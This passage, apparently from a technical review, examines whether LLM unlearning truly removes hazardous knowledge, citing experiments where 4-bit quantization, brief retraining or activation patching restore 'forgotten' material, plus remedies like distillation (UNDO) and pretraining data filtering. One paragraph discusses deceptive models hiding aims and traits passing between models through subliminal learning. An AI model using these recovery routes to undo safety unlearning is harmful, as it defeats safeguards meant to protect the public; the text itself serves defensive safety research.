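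Another possible reason is the way the model first learned the facts. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) taught models the same facts about fictional people in different ways, then compared how much other knowledge each model lost as it forgot. Models lost more of this knowledge when they had seen the facts to be forgotten in three wordings and the facts to be kept in only one, and when both kinds of fact shared a paragraph. However, unlearning worked better when all the facts came in three wordings than when all came in one.

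Hazardous biology probably appears in many wordings in pretraining data, but so does the harmless biology around it, so repetition alone may not make the hazardous material harder to unlearn. The mixing of the two in the same passages seems a more likely explanation for any difficulty. Wu and colleagues studied only fine-tuned models and left pretraining to future work. They also measured the models' outputs, not what retraining could recover.

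Popular unlearning benchmarks first train a model on the facts it must later unlearn. TOFU, for example, uses question-and-answer pairs about 200 invented authors. A method can do well on TOFU and still fail on knowledge from pretraining, the usual source of hazardous knowledge.

### How rounding can undo unlearning

Retraining takes some effort. Knowledge can also come back by accident, when a developer compresses the model. *Quantization* stores each weight in fewer bits by rounding it to one of a small number of values, and developers do this routinely to save memory. With N bits, the rounding rule in Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, is

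rounded weight = Δ × round(w / Δ), where Δ = (largest weight in the group) / 2^(N−1)

Δ is the distance between neighbouring values. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 200, an unrealistic figure that keeps the arithmetic simple. The step is then 200/8 = 25 with 4 bits and 200/128 ≈ 1.56 with 8 bits. If unlearning moves one weight from 30 to 33, rounding gives:

| | Original model | Unlearned model |
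|---|---|---|
| No rounding | 30 | 33 |
| 8 bits | 29.69 | 32.81 |
| 4 bits | 25 | 25 |

The change survives at 8 bits, but at 4 bits both weights become 25 and the unlearning is lost. A small change can still survive at 4 bits if the weight is close to a rounding boundary. For example, a move from 37 to 38 crosses the midpoint at 37.5, so the original weight rounds to 25 and the new one to 50. This is rare when changes are much smaller than the step.

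Unlearning usually makes very small changes to a model's weights, because developers use small training steps and a retain term to protect the model's other abilities. *QUAIL* (Mishra and Mehreen, 2026) measured these changes after applying gradient difference to a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. Weights changed by 0.00003 on average, and 83% did not change at all. When rounded to 4 bits, more than 99.9% of weights had the same value before and after unlearning. The gap between adjacent 4-bit values was 0.268, which is very coarse, because the whole network shared a single scale. *Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) calculates a smallest gap of about 0.00084 in a Llama 3.1 model for a common 4-bit format that uses many local scales. Even that is nearly thirty times the average change measured in *QUAIL*.

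Zhang and colleagues tested how rounding a model's weights affects unlearning on MUSE, a benchmark with two forget sets, BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels. They used gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation (NPO), which adapts DPO to lower the probability of unwanted text without needing a preferred answer. Averaged over the methods that protect other knowledge, the unlearned models kept 21% of the knowledge they were meant to lose before rounding, and 83% after rounding to 4 bits. Rounding to 8 bits made little difference.

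The Harry Potter results show what knowledge returned after unlearning. The copying score measures how closely a model's continuations of passages from the novels match the original text, and the question score measures how well it answers questions about the novels.

| Model | Copying, before rounding | Copying, 4 bits | Questions, before rounding | Questions, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 85.3 | 59.4 | 36.8 |
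| Never-exposed | 14.3 | 13.6 | 28.9 | 24.1 |
| Gradient difference | 0.0 | 17.9 | 2.9 | 33.7 |
| Gradient ascent, outputs held close to the original's on the retain set | 13.0 | 75.6 | 15.1 | 34.6 |
| NPO, with ordinary training on the retain set | 0.4 | 66.0 | 13.4 | 31.9 |
| NPO, outputs held close to the original's on the retain set | 12.4 | 70.9 | 13.7 | 34.2 |

Rounding uses no text from the novels, so the models cannot have learned anything about them from it. The passages must still have been in the weights. For three of the four methods, rounding brought copying most of the way back to the level of the rounded original model. With the fourth, gradient difference, copying rose only slightly above the level of the model that was never exposed to the novels.

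The question scores are weaker evidence. A model never exposed to the target text scores 24.1 at 4 bits, using general knowledge and the retained fan-written material, so part of the apparent recovery is knowledge that unlearning was not meant to remove. Before rounding, the unlearned models scored well below the never-exposed model, which means unlearning had suppressed too much.

Two more refined rounding methods, which use general text to limit rounding errors, gave similar results on the news articles. Gradient ascent without a retain term appeared immune only because it had ruined the model, which scored zero on everything before and after rounding.

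### Methods designed to resist reversal

Zhang and colleagues proposed a remedy called SURE, which takes larger training steps, so that changes to the weights exceed the rounding step, and updates only the parts of the network where the forget set produces the largest gradients. On the novels, SURE lowered the copying score at 4 bits from 66.0 to 0.0 for one version of NPO, and from 75.6 to 16.4 for one version of gradient ascent. The side effects varied. When SURE was combined with gradient difference, the model's score on a test of truthfulness fell from 35.1 to 0.2.

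Mishra and Mehreen tried to get larger weight changes indirectly. Their method, QUAIL, adds a penalty whenever an output score on the forget set stays too close to its old value:

penalty = max(0, m/2 − |new score − old score|)

where m is the chosen margin. They argue that a large enough difference in outputs forces weights across rounding boundaries. That does not follow, since many tiny changes can add up to a large change in output, as they did when DPO suppressed toxicity in GPT-2. Their own results on the news articles point the same way. At 4 bits, gradient difference had a copying score of 24.4, and the versions with the penalty scored between 24.2 and 37.0. The rounded original scored 36.2.

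Sadhu and colleagues' method, MANSU, changes the weights themselves, but only about 3% of them. It first traces which layers the model's answers to the forget questions causally depend on. Within those layers, it leaves alone the weights that matter most for other knowledge. It then enlarges any change smaller than a rounding step to a full step.

A different approach, ELM, edits mainly the early layers, where earlier research had located much of a model's factual knowledge. Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, use the model's own judgement of what an expert would write. They train it towards the distribution

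new P(text) ∝ P(text) × [P(text | a novice wrote it) / P(text | an expert wrote it)]^η

which makes text less likely the more it sounds like expertise in the forbidden subject. The exponent η sets the strength. Unlike RMU, this gives the model something definite to say instead, and ELM models write more fluently than RMU models on some networks when asked about the erased topic.

The table compares scores on WMDP's biology questions. The first two rows come from Gandikota and colleagues, who used Llama 3 8B Instruct, and the rest from Sadhu and colleagues, who used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Random guessing would score 25% on both tests.

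| Method | WMDP biology, original | After unlearning | After 4-bit rounding | MMLU, original and unlearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 71.3% | 46.2% | not reported | 63.7%, 56.5% |
| ELM | 71.3% | 32.2% | not reported | 63.7%, 61.6% |
| Gradient ascent | 76.3% | 26.0% | 31.0% | 60.3%, 23.5% |
| NPO | 76.3% | 44.3% | 42.3% | 60.3%, 56.3% |
| MANSU | 76.3% | 43.0% | 39.0% | 60.3%, 57.3% |

ELM has the best balance on this test, and it did about as well on larger models. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, it lowered the biology score from 82.4% to about 32%. It also withstood an automated search for adversarial prompts. Linear probes on its representations scored close to chance, but this is weak evidence of removal, because RMU passed the same test and Deeb and Roger still recovered most of what it had hidden. The main experiments on ELM did not include retraining.

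MANSU's score fell further after rounding, as intended, but at 39% it was still well above guessing. On Qwen 3 8B, MANSU left a score of 58%. Its lead over NPO on the Llama model was also small.

More surprisingly, rounding undid little of the other methods' unlearning. It raised their scores on the three WMDP subjects by at most 5 points on the Llama model and 13 points on Qwen. Yet Sadhu and colleagues found that the average changes in these methods were 47 to 828 times smaller than a rounding step. If rounding simply cancelled such changes, gradient ascent's score should have returned to about 76%, not 31%. One possible reason is that rounding cancels most small changes but magnifies the few that cross a boundary, like the weight that went from 37 to 38. Over billions of weights, the two effects can roughly balance. So although rounding undid much of the unlearning in Zhang's experiments,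 it is not a reliable test of whether a method has removed knowledge.

In *Forgetting Only What Matters*, Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026) choose whole layers to change. They rank layers by the size of the forget set's gradient divided by the size of the retain set's gradient, start with the highest-ranked layers, and add another if the model has not forgotten enough. On invented facts from TOFU, unlearning reduced their measure of copying from 5.80 to 1.24 out of 10, but it rose to 2.44 after 4-bit rounding, about the same as SURE combined with NPO (2.42). Adversarial prompts brought out forgotten content 11.6% of the time with the layer method, compared with 16.5% for SURE. Ranjan and colleagues do not claim to guarantee erasure. Their main experiments did not cover WMDP or retraining, and TOFU's facts are newly added to the model, which makes a method look good.

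Some methods are designed to resist further training. RepNoise replaces a model's representations of harmful text with noise throughout its layers, so that fine-tuning has little to build on. Deeb and Roger tested a model supplied by RepNoise's developers. They had to search more widely for suitable training conditions than with other methods, but the model eventually became as accurate on V as the original did after retraining, so the facts were still there. The added difficulty may still deter some people.

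The main experiments on MANSU also test only whether rounding recovers the knowledge, so neither of the two newer methods with published WMDP scores in the table has a result comparable to the 88% that Deeb and Roger measured in 2024. A low score after rounding rules out one easy way to recover the knowledge, but training on a few hundred related facts might still bring back the rest. For this reason, some researchers now train a new network to imitate the unlearned model instead of editing the original network.

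## What hiding looks like inside a network

In a small enough network, researchers can follow a feature from input to output and see which numbers an unlearning method changed. Large language models are too big to inspect this way, so researchers have to infer what the method left behind by testing what they can recover.

### Two features on one axis

Samanta and colleagues used an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Each input x is a list of 16 numbers, one per feature. A feature is present 10% of the time, with a strength between 0.2 and 1, and is otherwise zero. An encoder E squeezes the 16 numbers into 4, and a decoder U rebuilds them:

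h = Ex

output = ReLU(Uh + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b contains one constant for each output, called its *bias*.

Four numbers allow only four independent directions, so some of the 16 features must share them, which is called *superposition*. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small networks learn it when features are rare enough that two seldom occur together. In one arrangement, features A and B point in opposite directions along the same axis. If their strengths are a and b, the axis holds a − b, and the outputs for A and B are ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(b − a). When only A is present, at strength 0.6, its output is 0.6 and B's is 0. The arrangement fails when both are present, because their strengths partly or fully cancel.

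If A and B have exactly opposite directions, a linear edit that deletes B's direction also deletes A's, since both lie on one line. If the directions are only nearly opposite, a slanted projection can delete B and keep A intact. But Samanta and colleagues prove that it must stretch some other direction by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the cosine similarity between A and B. That minimum is 2.3 at ρ = −0.9 and 7.1 at ρ = −0.99. In their networks with ρ = −1, LEACE, which does not guarantee that A is preserved, reduced detection of B to chance but more than doubled the average squared error on A, from 0.020 to 0.044.

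### Silencing B and bringing it back

Training can silence B without harming A. Samanta and colleagues froze the encoder and trained the decoder further with an added penalty:

loss = average squared error over the 16 outputs + (B's output)²

If B has strength t, the loss terms that involve its output y are (y − t)²/16 + y², which are smallest at y = t/17, not at zero. Shrinking B's output to a seventeenth would leave B as easy to detect as before. But training usually pushed the sum for B below zero, so ReLU kept the output at zero whether or not B was present. The error on A did not change.

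The researchers measured detection as the chance that B's output is higher for a random input with B than for one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. Across 100 networks with A and B in opposite directions, the score after suppression was 0.505. Restoring B's bias to its earlier value raised the score to 0.815. The bias is the same for every input, so it cannot carry information about which inputs contain B. That information must already have been in the sum, hidden below zero. B's signal was certain to survive in h because the encoder was frozen, but the experiment showed that changing one number in the decoder was enough to expose much of it.

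A cruder repair replaced ReLU with the absolute value, which turns negative sums into positive outputs. Suppose the bias is −1, and the signal adds 0.3 when only B is present and subtracts 0.3 when only A is. The sums are −0.7 and −1.3, so the output rises to 0.7 for B and to 1.3 for A, the wrong feature.

| B's output | Detection score | Squared error, inputs with B | Squared error, inputs without B |
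|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed | 0.505 | 0.397 | 0.000 |
| Absolute value | 0.159 | 0.229 | 0.912 |
| Bias restored | 0.815 | 0.223 | 0.001 |

The two repairs look almost equally good on inputs that contain B. Only testing on inputs without B shows that the absolute-value repair recovered nothing useful, so any recovery experiment needs such negative examples.

### When the encoder could change too

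The same penalty had a different effect when training could also change the encoder. In 30 networks, the length of B's vector in the encoder, which determines how strongly B enters h, fell from 0.2000 to 0.0023. Restoring the bias now gave a detection score of 0.501, and the score of a linear probe on h fell from 0.867 to 0.511.

Most of this weakening came from the other 15 outputs. When the researchers trained only those outputs, with no penalty on B, B's length still fell to 0.0025. When they did the same but set B to zero in every input, its length stayed at 0.2000. Training on B's output alone reduced the length only to 0.1756. B occurred independently of the other features, so its signal could not help predict them. It only added noise to the directions they shared, so shrinking it reduced their errors.

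The equivalent of a retain term therefore did most of the erasing here, but that may not carry over to language models. If B had been correlated with the other features, keeping part of its signal could have benefited them. Hazardous biology is closely related to ordinary biology, so a retain term might preserve some of the hazardous knowledge.

A more flexible probe, built from decision trees, still detected the weakened B with a score of 0.722, compared with 0.931 before. The probe's score fell to chance after the researchers added a little random noise to h. So the same objective could either hide B or actually weaken it, depending on which weights were free to change, but even the weakening did not fully remove B.

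### Networks trained on logical formulas

Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, studied two-layer networks whose knowledge can be read from their weights. Each network learned to tell whether a list of true-or-false variables satisfies a formula such as "(x₆ and x₁₅ and x₁₁ and x₁₀) or (x₉ and x₃ and x₀ and x₇)". Each bracket, called a clause, stands for one concept. In the first layer, "positive" neurons have large weights for the variables of particular clauses, and "negative" neurons cancel false alarms.

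The researchers erased a clause in three ways. The first was gradient ascent. For the second, they trained a copy of the network further on the clause and subtracted the resulting change in weights, known as a *task vector*, from the original. For the third, distillation, they trained a new network from random weights to copy the old one, using only examples without the clause. They tuned each method so that the network no longer recognised the clause but still recognised the others. Then they retrained each resulting network for up to 60 rounds and recorded when it again accepted 80% of the inputs that satisfy the erased clause.

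| Method | Median rounds, retrained on the erased clause | Median rounds, retrained only on other clauses | Distance from original weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 37 (54% never recovered) | 0.000 to 0.002 |
| Task vector | 10 | 14 (17% never recovered) | 0.004 to 0.017 |
| Distillation | 17 | never recovered | about 1 |

A distance of 0 means that the weights for a clause point in the same direction as before, and 1 means that they are unrelated. After the first two methods, the erased clause was still plainly visible in the weights. The distilled network had never trained on the clause, so it serves as a rough proxy for a model that was never exposed to it. This network needed about twice as long to learn the clause. By the definition used here, the first two methods had suppressed the clause.

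Training on other clauses could bring the erased one back because it moved the weights back along the path that erasure had taken. For the task-vector method, on average at least 96% of the change lay along that path. Kodama and colleagues conclude that the old arrangement of weights suits all the clauses together, so training on some of them tends to restore the rest. However, their recovery measure counts only inputs that satisfy the erased clause, so a network that had become more likely to accept any input could also appear to have recovered it. The unchanged weights are better evidence that the clause survived.

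### Neurons that counteract an answer

In language models, researchers can only estimate which neurons promote an answer and which oppose it. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, did this in Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models with 3 billion parameters:

influence = neuron's activation × change in the answer's probability per unit of activation

If unlearning erased a fact, the positive influences behind it should shrink. Researchers found that with most of the common methods they tested, the negative influences grew by more than the positive ones shrank. They call the neurons responsible *spurious unlearning neurons*. These neurons appeared mainly in the attention modules, which determine which earlier words a model draws on, and they cut the links there between a question and its answer.

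A related effect appeared in Llama's middle and later layers. After unlearning with gradient difference, the researchers applied the model's last step early, at these layers, and the correct answer ranked above a random wrong one only about 20% of the time. Chance would be 50%, so the layers still contained information about the answer.

Their remedy, SSIUU, penalizes changes in the negative influences, so that training has to reduce the positive ones. After this training, the layers scored close to 50%. The researchers then retrained each model on a tenth of the forgotten facts about celebrities and tested it on the rest. Llama's accuracy returned to 68% after gradient ascent, 53% after RMU and 48% after gradient difference, but only 15% after SSIUU.

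The questions had three options, and the researchers tested only those that the unlearned model had answered wrongly, so new random guesses would score about 33%. The three higher figures therefore suggest real recovery, although the forget set had only about 33 questions. Llama's scores after retraining on unrelated instructions were all 33% or lower, so they are not evidence of recovery. SSIUU helped less on TOFU, which uses invented authors. After retraining, overlap with the correct answers rose from 18% to 32% with SSIUU and from 19% to 45% with gradient difference. The whole analysis also depends on one way of estimating influence.

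Two other studies support this picture. *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that unlearning left the value vectors that store knowledge essentially unchanged. It altered how strongly the deep layers activate those vectors, much as DPO did with toxicity in GPT-2. Restoring the original activations recovered much of the knowledge. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) found that representations stayed almost the same through the first two-thirds of the layers and diverged only in the later ones.

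### Knowledge left in the embeddings

Most unlearning methods edit the middle of a network, but some knowledge is stored before the first layer. A language model starts by looking up a fixed embedding for each token, and the embeddings of related tokens, such as "Hogwarts" and "wand", share features. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026) introduced EMBER, which splits embeddings into these shared features and subtracts those specific to an unwanted concept. It changes the embeddings of at most 0.14% of the vocabulary.

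Across 18 concepts, from Harry Potter to cannabis, EMBER alone lowered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 84% to 46% (guessing would score 25%). Random noise of the same size on the same tokens lowered accuracy only to 77%, so the direction of the edit mattered.

The comparison with RMU is the most informative. Accuracy was 23% after RMU alone and 22% after RMU with EMBER, so testing the models' answers could not distinguish the two. After retraining on text about the concept, accuracy rose to 70% without EMBER and 47% with it. The lowest accuracy after retraining for any combination was 35%. Suslik and colleagues had no model that had never been exposed to the concept, so they could not show how much of the increase was new learning, but the gap between 70% and 47% suggests that the embeddings had helped the knowledge return.

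The edits can damage a model's ordinary use of language. A model edited to forget Valentine's Day repeated itself when asked for a romantic film, though one edited to forget Harry Potter could still describe Prince Harry. EMBER edited only English tokens, so the same concept may remain accessible in other languages.

### How far small networks support conclusions about large ones

The autoencoder shows that a silent output can hide a usable signal, but not that large models hide knowledge in the same way. Samanta and colleagues deliberately placed A and B in opposite directions. When networks chose their own directions, opposite pairs arose in 5% of runs if the two features were independent, and in 48% if they never occurred together. Repairing the bias also worked less well in other designs. In 30 networks with learned directions, it raised detection only from 0.540 to 0.658, and with one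 extra layer in the decoder, detection reached just 0.538. Repairing a single number is therefore unlikely to work in a deep model, and if it failed there, that would not show that the knowledge had been removed. Elhage and colleagues also write that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

Larger networks also lack a clean baseline. *Suppression or Deletion* tested image classifiers by copying class-specific features from the original model into the unlearned one. Accuracy on a class of bird pictures rose from 0% to 100% with some unlearning methods, and stayed at 0% with one that resets whole layers. But it also rose to more than 99% in a classifier retrained without the birds, starting from a general pretrained model. The pretrained model may already have had the features, or the copied features may have supplied the answer.

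Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, reversed the direction of copying. They put the unlearned model's representation at one layer into the original model and measured how far the log-probability of the correct answer fell:

share erased at a layer = fall with the unlearned model's representation / fall with a never-exposed model's representation

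The score averages this over the layers that carry the knowledge and ranges from 0 (intact) to 1 (erased). In one case, reading the layers directly suggested that a fact was mostly gone (0.801), but the original model could still use most of what remained (0.209). One model trained to answer "I don't know" scored 0.624 on yes-or-no questions and below 0.05 on every other kind, so a single method can weaken some facts and only hide others.

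The measure behaved similarly in Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Models that had never seen half of the forget set scored 0.496, 0.482 and 0.455. But all these tests used TOFU's facts about invented authors, which the models had learned in fine-tuning. The comparison of unlearning methods also used only the smallest model.

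## Copying the behaviour of a model that never learned the material

In Kodama and colleagues' logic networks, an erased clause took longest to come back after *distillation*. This method trains one model, the student, to match the output probabilities of another, the teacher. Training reduces the *KL divergence*, the average of log(teacher's probability / student's probability) weighted by the teacher's probabilities. It is zero only when the two models' predictions are identical. Companies use distillation to turn large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues used it to separate a model's behaviour from what its weights hold.

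### Two students with the same outputs

The researchers pretrained two language models with 100 million parameters each. One was trained on about 2 billion tokens, half English and half Korean, and the other on about 1 billion tokens of English. The English-only model then served as the teacher for two students. One student started as a copy of the bilingual model, and the other started from random weights. Both trained on English and Korean text until they matched the teacher's probabilities almost exactly, including its poor predictions on Korean text.

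Neither student now seemed to know Korean, judging by its outputs. The researchers then trained both students and the teacher on about 8 million tokens of Korean text. Learning speed depends partly on the size of the training steps, so they tried ten step sizes for each model and used the best result at each check. The first student regained its Korean quickly, while the second learned it slowly, at about the same rate as the teacher.

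An arithmetic version of the experiment with 300-million-parameter models showed the same pattern. One model learned all four operations from equations and word problems, while the teacher learned only addition and subtraction. Two students copied this teacher, and the one that had once known how to multiply and divide learned these operations much faster in retraining. Even the teacher reached about 50% on multiplication and division after the retraining, so without a never-exposed model for comparison, a similar score could be mistaken for recovered knowledge.

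Gradient difference and RMU may fail because they push a model towards outputs or representations that no normal model would have, so a better target might have removed the knowledge. In this experiment the target was ideal, and the bilingual student matched it. Both students had the same teacher and ended up with nearly the same outputs, so the difference in relearning must come from their starting weights. Pretraining in general does not explain this difference, because the teacher was also pretrained, though on half as much text.

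Fast relearning does not quite prove that the weights still stored Korean. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) constructs a case in which a model recovers in a single training step even though its training excluded the data completely. It also constructs cases in which recovery speed varies while the information stays the same. Some of the bilingual student's head start may therefore come from weights that merely make Korean easy to learn. The student still does not meet the standard for removal, because anyone who wanted a Korean-speaking model would do better to start from it than from the model that was never exposed to Korean.

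### Unlearn, add noise, distil

A developer who already had a model that had never seen the material could use that model, so the practical version of the experiment uses a teacher that has gone through ordinary unlearning instead. Lee and colleagues made models unlearn Korean, or multiplication and division, with three methods: gradient difference, RMU and *maximum entropy*, which trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens. They then distilled each unlearned model into a student that started with random weights.

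Maximum entropy raised the prediction error on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38, roughly the error of a model that gives every token the same probability. The error on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99. Gradient difference raised the Korean error to 35.1, far worse than giving every token the same probability.

The distilled students resisted relearning better than the unlearned models they copied, and some did nearly as well as a model never exposed to the material. The weakest result came from RMU on arithmetic, where the teacher had not unlearned well. Getting multiplication and division below 10% accuracy with RMU also lowered accuracy on addition and subtraction from 87.5% to 61.5%. Maximum entropy lowered multiplication and division to about 1% and kept addition and subtraction at 79.5%.

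Starting from random weights costs about as much as pretraining again, so the researchers also tried damaging the unlearned model only partly. Their method, UNDO (unlearn, noise, distil on outputs), makes the student by mixing each of the unlearned model's weights with random noise:

new weight = (1 − α) × old weight + α × β × noise

The noise has the scale of a freshly initialised network, α sets how much of the old weight to replace, and β scales the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.2 plus a small random amount. The damaged student then trains to match the undamaged unlearned model until it regains 95% of that model's performance on the retain set. A larger α made the student more resistant to relearning but slower to repair, while β mattered much less. An α of 0.2 was enough to help noticeably with Korean, but arithmetic needed at least 0.55.

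At its strongest setting, UNDO was as resistant to relearning as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data. It used 60% to 80% of the compute that retraining takes and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, because the distillation step can use the rest without labels.

One researcher who commented on the team's announcement was disappointed that UNDO took about 30% of the compute of full retraining to get half of its robustness. The commenter had hoped for nearly all of the robustness with 1% of the compute. The commenter also doubted that the labelling advantage was special to UNDO, since a developer could train a classifier that needs little compute on the same few labels and use it to filter the whole corpus. The team replied that developers can check an unlearned model's behaviour before distilling it, whereas the effects of filtering appear only after pretraining.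 They were also surprised that distillation had needed about as much compute as pretraining, and suspected that theirs was inefficient.

The results on WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge, were positive but weaker. The researchers used Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, and could afford to distil on only 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the amount Google had used for pretraining. In the small models, an α of 0.6 had required 20% to 35% of the pretraining data. Gemma therefore recovered from only light damage, as its scores on the general test MMLU show:

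| α | MMLU after distillation |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25%, the same as guessing |

With α = 0.25, UNDO made relearning harder in both biology and cybersecurity, whether the first step was maximum entropy or RMU. But it also reduced the model's general ability, and taking that loss into account, it did about as well as rival methods. The researchers attribute this to the short distillation and expect that a company with the full pretraining data would get better results. The small-model results make this plausible, but the researchers did not test it.

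### What a student can inherit

Distillation removes only what the teacher's probabilities do not reveal. The team gives the example of a model that knows a company has data centres in two towns, one of which should stay secret. Even if a developer deleted every sentence about the secret centre from the student's training text, the teacher would still give both towns a high probability on a harmless sentence about the other centre. The student would learn both locations from those probabilities, so the teacher has to unlearn the secret one before distillation.

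*Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) shows the leak in a controlled setting. Teacher models memorised a finite set of input-label pairs. Students trained on the teachers' probabilities for only a fraction of those inputs still learned something about the pairs they had never seen.

Making the teacher unlearn something before distillation does not always stop the student from learning it. In a side experiment, Lee and colleagues made a small model unlearn how to tell stories involving trees, then distilled it. The student relearned the skill easily, which they say would not have happened with filtered data. Trees appear in much the same contexts as everything else in a children's story, whereas Korean text looks nothing like English. Hazardous biology overlaps so much with ordinary biology that it is probably more like the tree case than the Korean one.

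Bruce Lee, the paper's first author, suggested in a later essay that distillation might even help with a deceptive model, one that behaves well while hiding other aims. A newly initialised student would learn the teacher's good behaviour but not its hidden aims. Lee cited research on *subliminal learning*, in which a student picks up a teacher's trait from unrelated data. For example, a model trained to favour a particular animal writes lists of numbers, and a student trained on those lists comes to favour the same animal. Early experiments had found this only when teacher and student started from the same weights, so Lee expected that using a newly initialised student would prevent it.

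That explanation now looks too strong. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer between models with different starting weights, training data and architectures. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students preferred the teacher's preferred animal more strongly than any control student did, and the median rise in its probability among them was 35 percentage points. With different starting weights and a different order of training data, 19% of students did, with a median rise of only 0.8 points, although the largest was 61. Changing both weakens the transfer a great deal but does not reliably stop it. The traits were simple preferences and the students were already pretrained, so the experiment tests Lee's explanation more directly than it tests UNDO.

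### Whether cheap removal is possible

The same essay, from late 2025, argues more broadly that robust unlearning with little compute may be impossible in today's dense networks, where almost every weight takes part in almost every computation. Training keeps whatever weights are useful for prediction, and the same weights end up supporting many abilities, so what people think of as a single capability is not a separate part that someone could cut out. Removing it means reorganising the structure that supports it, and the compute required grows with the amount of structure involved. A method that uses little compute leaves most of that structure intact, and further training only has to reconnect it to the output.

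Lee concludes that robust removal requires substantial damage to the network, though damage alone is not enough, and suspects that no method that uses little compute will ever work. Lee allows that suppression using little compute may be enough where the risk is modest, and that the problem might become solvable if the largest models were sparse and fully interpretable.

The matched-output experiment supports only part of this. It shows that training a model to give the right outputs does not reliably make it lose what it no longer needs. But the experiment tested only one kind of low-compute training, which stops changing the weights once the outputs match. A method that acts directly on the weights or representations might do better. Lee also has no formal argument that retraining must recover the old structure.

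Extending these results to large models is a further extrapolation. The clean comparisons used models of 100 and 300 million parameters, and the material to be removed was a whole language or half of basic arithmetic. In the paper's discussion, the team expected single facts, which often sit in particular parts of a network, to be easier to remove than broad abilities such as deception.

Several later experiments fit Lee's pessimism. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) retrained models that had been treated with a range of well-known unlearning methods, some of them designed to resist retraining. None of the methods prevented the models from relearning WMDP's biology material when the search over training settings was wide enough. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) reports the same of every method it tested, including its own, K-FADE. K-FADE held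 up better than the other methods when the further training used general Wikipedia text, but not when it used related documents. A company that keeps control of the weights can reapply the K-FADE update with little compute after each round of fine-tuning, but this doesn't help once it has published the weights. These failures count against the existing methods but cannot show that every future method will fail.

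Other results suggest that methods that need little compute can at least make recovery harder. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) adds a step that targets the minor components of a model's representations, the directions along which they vary least. With this step, models recovered less of the unlearned material on WMDP and on Deeb and Roger's dates of historical events, and they largely kept their MMLU scores. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tested a method called BECON on the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr. After retraining on 60 samples of hazardous biology, a model unlearned with NPO alone answered 63% of the WMDP biology questions correctly. With BECON added, it answered 36% correctly, where guessing would give 25%. Sixty samples are very few next to the 8 million tokens of Korean, so this result is good evidence that BECON hinders casual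 attempts at recovery but only weak evidence that it would hinder a determined one.

Lee's claim about damage also needs qualifying. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that robustness depends more on which weights an edit changes than on how much it changes them. A large edit can look robust when it has mostly changed weights that the retained knowledge depends on, while a small one can be robust if it changes the weights that matter for the forget set. If that holds for knowledge from pretraining, removal might do less damage than Lee expects.

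The nearest thing to a cheap version of the never-exposed teacher comes from Luong and Chen (2026), in *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead*. Their method, SHIFT, applies to material that a model learned in fine-tuning, and it needs a copy of the weights from before. Suppose it moves the weights halfway back to that copy, which undoes half of everything fine-tuning taught. Brief training on the retain set then restores the part worth keeping, so what remains missing is about half of what only the forget set had taught. Doubling the change gives an estimate of the never-exposed model:

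estimate = current model + (1/ρ) × (shrunk and retrained model − current model)

where ρ is the fraction moved back, here one half. The method applies this formula to the model's predictions on the forget set, trains the model to match the result, and repeats the process.

Luong and Chen prove that the estimate is exact if the network responds linearly to changes in its weights and the retraining runs to completion. Real networks do not meet these conditions, but in one test on TOFU's invented authors, the estimate captured about 80% of the true gap. Across the TOFU tests, SHIFT came on average 3.7 times closer to the never-exposed model than the next-best method did, and it stayed close under relearning.

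This is the best case so far against Lee's claim, but it covers only material added late. A model picks up hazardous biology throughout pretraining, so the only earlier weights certain to be free of it may be the random initial ones. UNDO roughly moves the weights back towards those, and it needed so much compute because the model then had to be repaired.

Lee sees distillation as the practical way forward because companies already use it, but also sees an opportunity to plan for removal before pretraining. Developers would have to decide in advance what they may later want to remove, then train the network so that this material affects only a designated set of weights, which they could later delete. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tested one such method, selective gradient masking. The resulting model needed 350 steps of further training to regain the removed knowledge, as many as a model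 trained on strictly filtered data, while a model unlearned with RMU needed at most 50.

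## Leaving the material out of the training data

Developers who decide before pretraining what a model should not know can filter that material out of its training data. Later training can then uncover only what the model learned from material the filter missed.

### The "Deep Ignorance" experiment

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried leaving out the hazardous biology that WMDP covers. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion tokens formed an *annealing* phase, which uses more specialised and instructional text.

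The filter had two stages. A program first searched every document for terms from a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. About 91.6% of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two of these terms and stayed in without further checks. A small classifier then selected which of the rest to discard. Because it processed so few documents, it used only 0.83% as much compute as training.

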